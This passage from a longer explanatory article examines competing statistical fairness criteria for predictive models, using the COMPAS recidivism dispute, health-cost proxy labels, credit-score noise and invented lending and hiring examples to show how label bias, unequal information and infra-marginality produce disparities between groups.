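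When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail to meet them. The simplest score that meets them assigns everyone the base rate, which does not help in choosing among applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a loan officer's judgement.

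### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It relies on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked for new arrests over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 or more as "higher risk". A positive here is a defendant marked as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains these counts and rates, apart from the base rates, which follow from the counts:

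| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, marked higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, marked low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, marked higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, marked low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate (new arrest)** | **51%** | **39%** |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **PPV** | **63%** | **59%** |

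ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, it had marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk mark was about equally accurate for both races, which is predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, in a separate rebuttal, showed that the scores were also calibrated. Chouldechova checked the data and found that both sides had their facts right. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones, but its error rates differed between the races at every cut-off.

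ProPublica looked at the defendants with no new arrest and asked how many of them COMPAS had marked as higher risk, while Northpointe looked at the defendants marked as higher risk and asked how many had a new arrest. ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly marked, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who sees the mark and has to decide how much to rely on it.

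Much of the gap in false positive rates follows from the base rates. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, their false positive rate under the formula would still have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Differences in criminal history do not explain all of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being marked higher-risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

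*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica reported. The data also record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova warned that if police catch offenders from one group more often, every comparison in the table may mislead.

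ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of scholars, working independently, concluded that no formula could satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates while arrest rates differed between races. Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the paper that proposed equalised odds, objected that under predictive parity one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The positive predictive value, which is the share of higher-risk marks that proved correct, stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a higher-risk mark no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Broward County did not change how it used the scores.

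### Infra-marginality

Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. Suppose a group C of 1,000 applicants also has a base rate of 80%, but half score 0.90 and half score 0.70. The lender accepts only those who score 0.90, of whom 450 repay and 50 default. The false positive rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the false negative rate is 350 out of 800, or 44%, compared with 20% and 30% for group A. The lender used the same threshold and equally well-calibrated scores for both groups, which differ only in how risk is spread among their applicants.

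Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats applicants at the margin, close to the 0.8 threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin. The lender applies the same threshold to both groups, although the false negative rates of 30% in group A and 70% in group B might suggest that it demands more of group B.

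Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are a poor measure of fairness, and that equalising them can harm both groups. They estimated the risk that each defendant in Broward County would be arrested for a new violent crime, as 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were. They then imagined a court that should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. To equalise false positive rates with the least harm, the court would need a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures in reverse, but the rest of its argument fits only this order.) The court would then detain white defendants it should release. It would also release Black defendants it should detain, and the victims of any violence they committed would mostly be Black.

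A group's false positive rate can fall because predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into increasingly large categories and gave everyone in a category its average score. This bunched the scores around the average, so fewer people exceeded the threshold. By the time the false positive rates of the two races were equal, the AUC of the scores for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so random scores would have an AUC of 0.50.

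The spread of scores is held fixed in this argument, but it depends partly on which features the lender collects. The 700 people in group B who score 0.50 may be a mixture of good and bad risks whom a lender with more information could tell apart. In that case the group's high false negative rate does indicate a problem, but with the lender's data rather than the threshold.

People outside the field also seem to care about the cause of a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate imaginary cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants preferred a final model that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when they weren't told how accurate those separate models were. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often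 judged it fairer to preserve the difference, but less so if it seemed to come from unbalanced data. The researchers recruited largely through a university engineering department and data-science groups, so the results may not reflect wider opinion.

### Which criteria does fairness require?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that everyone in the COMPAS dispute could claim to treat like cases alike. Defenders of calibration consider two people alike if the evidence about them is the same, while defenders of equalised odds consider them alike if both go on to reoffend or neither does. A court can act only on the evidence, since nobody knows the outcome yet, but a defendant who will not reoffend gains little from hearing that people with her score often do.

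In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examined eleven proposed criteria and argued that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. He considered only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group, not how the predictions are used.

His argument rests on an example summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. No other information would improve the predictions, and the algorithm treats every coin the same way.

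Now put 100 of these people in each of two rooms, with invented figures. In the first room, 60 coins have a 0.8 chance of heads and 40 have a 0.05 chance. In the second, 50 coins have a 0.6 chance and 50 have a 0.4 chance. The expected share of heads is 50% in both rooms, so base rates are equal. These are the expected results:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
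| PPV | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds, but it is hard to see how it wrongs anyone in the second room. If the algorithm is fair, none of these criteria is necessary for fairness.

*People Are Not Coins*, a reply to this argument, accepts the conclusion about the coins but denies that it applies to most predictions about people. The algorithm judges each person by their own coin, while a lender judges an applicant by how other people with similar features have behaved. The paramedics' scores, for example, were lowered because workers in other occupations repaid less often. The reply argues that this difference matters morally, so fairness might require a criterion for loans that it does not require for coins. This blocks a direct inference from coins to loans,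 but it does not show which criterion lenders must meet.

Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) defends comparing error rates across groups. She argues that predictive parity bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She favours the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which for COMPAS was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. Such a gap may mean that the people who built or use the tool care less about wrongly detaining members of one group. Hellman treats the gap as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that it is unfair in itself. Babic and Johnson King (2025), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly take differences in the balance of errors as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about each group.

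Infra-marginality weakens that evidence. In the coin example, the ratio is 6 in the first room and 1 in the second, although the algorithm uses the same cut-off for everyone. The lender's ratios are about 0.67 for group A and 0.07 for group B, although it assigns the same values to defaults and repaid loans in both groups. An unequal ratio is therefore weak evidence of anyone's priorities unless an investigator also knows how risk is spread in each group. Hedden allows that violating a criterion may be some evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

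Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. By this criterion, the algorithm in the coin example is not unfair, because nobody can improve its predictions. A lender's model might be unfair if the lender has never looked for better data on group B.

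Hedden defends calibration on the grounds that a score should have the same value as evidence whatever a person's group. Hu (2025) answers that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping unless it is perfectly accurate. In the first lending example, the score of 0.70 was calibrated for the 200 applicants who received it, but not for the lower-risk and higher-risk applicants that bank transactions might have revealed among them. A defender of calibration can require it only for groups that matter socially, but then needs a moral reason for choosing those groups.

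Other critics doubt that any such formula can settle what is fair. Green and Hu (2018) argue that researchers who present a conflict between statistics as the impossibility of fairness are "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, which also depends on the organisation that uses it.

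### Fair by merit, still unequal

Kasy objects that most of the criteria serve the decision-maker. They allow unequal treatment when differences in merit explain it, and they define merit as a person's contribution to the decision-maker's goal. In his example, a company promotes the employees it predicts will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because its algorithm predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, since the predictions serve profit as intended.

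Better prediction reconciles the criteria but leaves this kind of inequality in place. A lender with perfect foresight would accept the 800 people in group A and the 600 in group B who would repay. Its error rates would be zero and its PPV 100% in both groups, so it would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. Group B would still get a quarter fewer loans than group A, even if past discrimination were the only reason its members were less able to repay.

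Kasy concludes that the contradictions between the criteria vanish when profits are maximised. That holds only if the decision-maker can foresee outcomes almost perfectly. He proves that, among people with the same outcome y, the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates is at most

[R / min(w, 1 − w)] × [1 / P(G = A, Y = y) + 1 / P(G = B, Y = y)]

where w is the break-even threshold and R is the average profit lost compared with perfect foresight, on a scale where a repaid loan earns 1 − w and a default costs w. For the lender with groups A and B, w is 0.8 and R is 0.09, and the limit on the gap comes to more than 2 for repayers and more than 6 for defaulters. A gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so the result places no restriction on this lender. It already makes as much profit as its scores allow, and it violates equalised odds by a wide margin.

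Kasy's objection about inequality does not depend on that result. He proposes judging an algorithm by its effect on people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. Suppose a university admits students from an underrepresented minority with lower predicted grades. An auditor who measures fairness by predicted grades will call the policy biased, but someone who considers how a degree affects each student's prospects may approve of it. Kasy's approach requires judgements about whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much extra weight to give the worse-off.

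Equal acceptance rates would not guarantee equal welfare either. To match the 60% acceptance rate of group A, the lender would have to accept 300 people from group B who score 0.50. Half of them would default and damage their credit records.

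## Labels that stand in for the real goal

Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare a decision or a score with a recorded outcome, on the assumption that this outcome is the one that matters. But it is often a proxy, a label used in place of the real goal. A court wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but its records show arrests. A hospital looking for its sickest patients has records of what each patient's care cost, and an employer looking for able staff has past managers' ratings. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) points out that financial data have no variable for creditworthiness either.

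A system can predict a proxy very well and still be unfair if the proxy's errors fall unevenly on different groups:

recorded label = true outcome + error

Averaging within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in recorded labels = gap in true outcomes + gap in average errors

If a label's average error is the same in both groups, it shifts everyone's score but doesn't change the gap between the groups. If the average error differs between the groups, the model learns that difference too. Researchers call this label bias.

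Suppose that 78% of borrowers in each of two groups repay their loans. At the branches that serve one group, staff let half of the defaulters roll their debt into a new loan. The staff record the old loans as repaid, but the new ones also fail. The records now show repayment rates of 89% and 78%. If the lender knows nothing else about its applicants, it accepts everyone in the group with the inflated rate and refuses everyone in the other. It expects to earn 0.45 units per loan but loses 0.1.

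### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Another invented example has 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods. In each group, 400 commit one new offence, but the police are twice as likely to make an arrest in Northside.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a new offence | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Chance of arrest per offence | 50% | 25% |
| New arrests | 200 | 100 |
| Accurate score for arrest | 20% | 10% |
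| Average error in the label | −20 points | −30 points |

A model that accurately predicts arrest scores Northside defendants as twice as risky as the others. A court that detains everyone who scores above 15% will detain all of the Northside defendants and none of the others, even though detaining either group would prevent the same number of offences.

People who behave alike are arrested or ticketed at different rates in different places. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two studies that measured behaviour separately from police enforcement. One used surveys and street observation in Seattle and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The other tracked the movement of mobile phones and found that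 speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

An auditor who checks the Northside and Southside scores against later arrests will find nothing wrong, because 20% of the people who score 20% are arrested, as are 10% of those who score 10%. More data would bring the scores closer to the arrest rates, which are the wrong target. The worse model even does better on this test. Giving everyone a score of 15% would correctly treat the neighbourhoods as equal, but the auditor would find that score too low for Northside and too high for Southside, and the average squared error would rise from 0.125 to 0.1275.

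Comparing error rates does not help, because the auditor would count offenders the police missed as people who did nothing. These missed offenders make up a quarter of the Northside defendants with no new arrest and a third of those in Southside. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) therefore describes bias from proxies as harder to detect than other kinds. To find it, an auditor needs a second measure closer to the real goal.

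### Health costs as a measure of illness

The best-known study of a proxy label had such a measure. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined commercial software that selects patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary-care appointments, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The study did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro. According to an article reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th might enrol, depending on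 their doctor's advice.

The software's designers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarizes health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning. But people who are equally sick don't all spend the same amount on care. Black patients in the US are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients use medical services less, even with insurance, because of distance and lack of time. Patients who expect biased treatment may also trust their doctors less and ask for less care.

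The researchers derived the risk scores from insurance claims and used medical records to see how ill people were. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with the same scores. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by NIHCM, a US health-policy institute. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure, and worse test results for anaemia and cholesterol.

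To estimate how many people the error excluded, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 18% to 47%. They also tried other labels. When the model took account of the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have in the next year, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

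The software was built to predict cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues note in their playbook that it did so accurately for Black and white patients alike. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured variable.

The evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit noted in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since an illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that such labels can reflect access to care as well as disease. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than one illness. The blood tests are somewhat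 reassuring because they depend less on a doctor's judgement, but results exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

### What researchers have found since

Spending has also been a misleading measure in other health decisions, including some that involved no learned model. In 2020, US hospitals received pandemic relief under the CARES Act. Among hospitals that received the same amount, those in counties with many Black residents had greater needs related to COVID-19, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2020). The researchers traced the disparity to hospital revenue, which is lower where patients receive less treatment.

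After working with dozens of health organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues reported that algorithms built to predict the wrong target were far more common than algorithms that predicted the right target but did so poorly for some groups. Their report draws on their experience as specialists who look for such problems, not on a random survey.

A later test produced a more mixed result. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) measured how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients classified as high-risk by predicted total costs, this measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients. When the researchers used predicted chronic conditions to define high risk instead, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, however, racial differences remained whichever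 label they used.

Some lung-cancer screening models predict whether a person will develop the disease, while others predict how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reports the concern that a model of life-years gained may partly predict those conditions. It could then rank a Black smoker below a white smoker with the same cancer risk because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that the Black smoker has fewer years to gain.

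### A wrong record and an unjust world

Measurement bias occurs when a record misstates what it is supposed to measure, as when an arrest record omits most of Southside's offences. Historical bias occurs when the record is accurate but reflects an injustice, as with the nurse who really was less likely to repay because her hospital underpaid her. In the equation for the gap in recorded labels, measurement bias is part of the gap in errors, and historical bias is part of the gap in true outcomes. A better label can therefore remove measurement bias but not historical bias.

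The same data can reflect past inequality and also mismeasure the real goal. The hospital's cost figures were correct to the dollar, so they would have been an accurate label for an insurer forecasting only its spending, even though unequal access to care had shaped them. Using them to find the sickest patients introduced measurement error.

Records alone cannot show how much of a gap between two groups is error. If a lender's files show repayment rates of 90% for one group and 80% for the other, the true rates may differ by 10 points, by 5 or not at all. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two assumptions that people make about such gaps. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the record closely matches the underlying trait, so the gap is real. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups do not differ in the underlying trait,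 so the gap comes from how the record was made. The paper also allows a moral version of the second assumption, in which the groups may differ but the decision-maker ought to treat them as equal.

Each assumption supports a different fairness criterion. Someone who trusts the data can aim for individual fairness, which means treating people with similar records alike. Someone who believes the groups are equal will favour demographic parity, since a fair process should then accept them at equal rates. Friedler and co-authors show that a method suited to one assumption can be unfair if the other is true.

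A wrong assumption about the gap can cost the lender money. Suppose the lender assumes equality and adds 10 points to every score in the group with the 80% rate, so an applicant at 0.75 rises to 0.85 and gets a loan. If the gap was an error, the lender earns 0.25 units on average. If the gap was real, it loses 0.25 units on average, and the applicant has a one-in-four chance of default. An independent measure might show how much of the gap is real, as the phone data did for speeding, and the truth might well lie between the two assumptions. But no measure could settle the moral version of the equality assumption.

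### When extra information makes decisions worse

A model can pass on an error in its training labels that differs by group only if its features help it tell the groups apart. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using past evaluators' ratings, the kind of label an employer might use. They treated admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy as correct. They then raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores.

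The models had no field for gender. They worked mainly from embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the text of essays, letters and CVs. But the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. The researchers also used language models to rewrite the applications with male or female names, pronouns and other cues. The average advantage of the male version was

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

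where −0.67 is the advantage without any added bias (a small disadvantage for men) and 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the apparent gender. With b at 1, the male version gained about 1.2 points. With b at 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

Developers usually give a model every feature that improves its predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this can backfire. Imagine two defendants with two past arrests each, one from Northside and one from Southside, and suppose that police arrest people for exactly half of the offences in Northside and a quarter in Southside. The Northside defendant has committed 4 offences and the Southside defendant 8. People in both places average 6, and each defendant's future offending falls halfway between their own past and that average:

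| | Northside defendant | Southside defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Using neighbourhood as an input improves a model's arrest predictions, but the model then rates the Northside defendant as the greater risk when the Southside defendant will commit more offences. A model based only on past arrests gives them the same score, which is a smaller error.

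The theorem compares the squared error of the two models, measured against the true outcome:

change in error from adding a feature = V − 2C

V is the variance that the feature adds to the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and C is the average covariance between their new scores and their true outcomes. If C is zero or negative, any feature that changes the scores makes them worse. For the two defendants, V is about 0.14 and C is −0.375, so the error rises by about 0.89. If the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the features, extra information generally helps, as the usual advice assumes.

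C depends on the true outcome, which developers seldom observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, but they had to simulate the true offending. Adding location made the predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It made them better if those people were enough more likely to reoffend.

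The health data allowed a more direct test because they included illness as well as cost. Using a synthetic version released by the 2019 study's researchers, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

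Dropping features also risks introducing bias. Isley and colleagues found the 0.67-point disadvantage for men before they added any bias to the labels, and it almost vanished when they gave the model more information about applicants' past performance. They suggest that the embeddings had missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used signs of gender instead. The same could explain why a well-known Amazon hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool may have lacked facts about the applicants that mattered for the job, although most accounts blame biased hiring records.

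## Unequal information about different groups

A lender with correct labels and no prejudice can still treat groups unequally, because its records are more informative about some applicants than about others. Suppose 70% of long-settled applicants and 70% of recent immigrants would repay. The lender's data split the settled applicants into two halves with repayment rates of 90% and 50%, and the immigrants into two halves with rates of 75% and 65%. The lender uses these rates as scores, so all four scores are calibrated. If it accepts only applicants who score at least 80%, it accepts half of the settled applicants and none of the immigrants.

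The lender may simply have too few examples, as it did for the paramedics. More records of the same kind would fix this.

Features can also be noisier for one group than for another. A payslip gives a nurse's income to the dollar, but the lender may have to estimate a street trader's income from three months of bank deposits. With a million more traders' files, the lender could measure precisely how weakly deposits predict repayment, but each trader's score would be as uncertain as before. To reduce that uncertainty, the lender needs a better measure of income.

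A feature can also be informative only for the majority. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's warning that "statistical patterns that apply to the majority might be invalid within a minority group". Suppose that only 210 of 300 civilians who recently moved repay, because civilians often move after falling behind on rent. Of 100 soldiers who recently moved, 85 repay, because the army decides when they move. If the data doesn't show who is a soldier, the model gives all 400 a score of about 0.74. The lender refuses all of them, although each loan to a soldier would earn 0.25 units on average. Recording each applicant's employer would help, but collecting more records with the same fields would not.

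Noise in features can produce unequal errors even when it affects everyone equally. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that noise weakens the relationship a model finds between a feature and the outcome, so its predictions move towards the overall average. Large groups tend to be close to that average because they contribute most of the data behind it. A small group with a much higher true average gets predictions that are too low.

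### Equal ability, unequal signals

Economists call unequal treatment statistical discrimination when it is based on statistics about groups rather than dislike of them. Edmund Phelps set out an early model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the idea to explain how a model can have a disparate impact even if its training data are representative of the population.

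In a version of Phelps's model, an employer tests applicants from local and foreign schools. Ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The employer sees only a test result, or signal:

signal = ability + noise

The test suits the local curriculum, so the noise has a variance of 0.25 for local applicants and 1 for foreign ones. The best estimate of ability pulls each signal towards the average of 0:

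estimate = signal / (1 + noise variance)

This multiplies local signals by 1/1.25, or 0.8, and foreign signals by 1/2, or 0.5. The same kind of adjustment lowered the paramedics' scores. The estimates for foreign applicants end up closer to the average, with a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for local applicants.

| | Local | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1 |
| Signal multiplied by | 0.8 | 0.5 |
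| Signal needed for an estimate of 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| **Accepted if the estimate is above 1** | **13.2%** | **7.9%** |
| **Accepted if the estimate is above −1** | **86.8%** | **92.1%** |

With a threshold of 1, the employer accepts 64% of the local applicants whose true ability exceeds 1, but only 33% of such foreign applicants. With a threshold of −1, as for a job that most people can do, local applicants are at a disadvantage instead. The employer accepts 67% of the foreign applicants whose true ability is below −1, but 36% of such local applicants.

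In this model, poor information hurts a group whose average member falls below the threshold and helps a group whose average member is above it. The same can happen with loans. Suppose 85% of settled applicants and 85% of immigrants would repay, but the lender has less information about immigrants. Its data might split the settled applicants into halves with repayment rates of 95% and 75%, and the immigrants into halves with rates of 88% and 82%. With a threshold between 75% and 82%, the lender would accept every immigrant but only half of the settled applicants.

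The employer's estimates are correct on average for both groups, but it accepts a local applicant with a signal of 1.5 and rejects a foreign applicant with the same signal. Suppose a law forbids it to consider where applicants studied. If the groups are equally large, the best single multiplier is 1/1.625, or about 0.62, so everyone needs a signal of 1.625 to reach an estimate of 1. Foreign applicants' signals are more spread out, so more of these applicants pass, some through luck. The employer now accepts 12.5% of foreign applicants and 7.3% of local ones, which reverses the original inequality.

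Noisy signals also reduce the reward for improving one's ability. If a foreign applicant raises her ability by 1, the estimate of it rises by only 0.5 on average, compared with 0.8 for a local applicant. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites a 1998 model in which minorities therefore have less incentive to acquire skills, even if the groups start out equally skilled.

### Which gaps more data can close

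Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied the split of error into bias, variance and noise to the difference between two groups:

gap in error = gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance

More records reduce the variance, and a more flexible type of model can reduce the bias. Noise here is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, so reducing it requires new features. Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise the groups' errors only by predicting worse than it could for at least one of them.

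To find out how much more data would help, they trained models on increasingly large samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of records and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Take an invented case in which a is 1 and b is 0.5 for two groups. The majority has 10,000 records and a c of 0.10, so its error is 0.11. The minority has 100 records and a c of 0.15, so its error is 0.25. Raising the minority's records to 10,000 would cut its error to 0.16 and the gap from 14 points to 5. The last 5 points would require a better type of model or new features.

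In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used US census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using gender. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, in which case classifying managerial jobs more finely could help.

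In another experiment, the researchers predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Their results suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

Counting each group's records does not show which group gets the worst predictions, because it is not always the smallest. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data. Black and Hispanic patients died at almost the same rate, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

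Error gaps are also an imperfect guide to which groups are poorly measured. Chen and colleagues estimated that predictions of income contained more noise for men than for women. But outside management, 26% of men and only 9% of women earned more than $50,000. Guessing that nobody earned that much would use no information about individuals, and it would be wrong for 26% of those men and 9% of those women. The higher noise for men therefore does not show that the census features were less informative about them.

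### Noise in US credit scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured unequal information in US mortgage lending. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, with property records and data on lenders, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

Since refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or other non-mortgage debt within two years. The score's AUC for predicting this was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

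A better model would probably not have helped much. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 features of credit reports. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving small groups more weight, but neither meaningfully narrowed the gap.

The main problem was the information in the credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with past defaults or few types of loan. Differences in what the files contained accounted for 46% to 53% of the gaps in AUC between groups. Most of the rest arose among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable.

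To work out how noise affects lending decisions, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants near the threshold were. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more there shortly before an examination. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the default rate at the margin, which was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, their marginal loans would have been safer, so the similar rates give no sign that banks did this.

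Blattner and Nelson then fitted a model of lenders who discount noisy signals as Phelps's employer does. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. When they simulated equally precise scores without changing anyone's underlying risk of default, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the more precise scores also led lenders to refuse some high-risk applicants they had been approving.

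The estimate that noise explains half of the approval gap depends on strong assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions of risk and perfect competition between lenders. The finding that scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants is firmer, because Blattner and Nelson could measure accuracy without those assumptions. A lender can't fix thin credit files by changing its software, though Blattner suggested to the Stanford Graduate School of Business that lenders could approve some people with low scores to see who repays.

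### When another sample would change the decision

Variance also affects individual scores. An applicant with few similar people in the loan records may score 0.82, but might have scored 0.76 if the lender had trained its model on a slightly different sample of loans.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They drew new training sets at random from the original one, so that each new set repeated some people and left out others. They typically trained 101 models in this way and compared their predictions for the same person. Self-consistency is the chance that two of the models agree:

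self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / [n(n − 1)]

where a models predict one outcome, b predict the other, and n is the total. If the models split 91 to 10, self-consistency is 0.82. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the prediction is effectively a coin toss.

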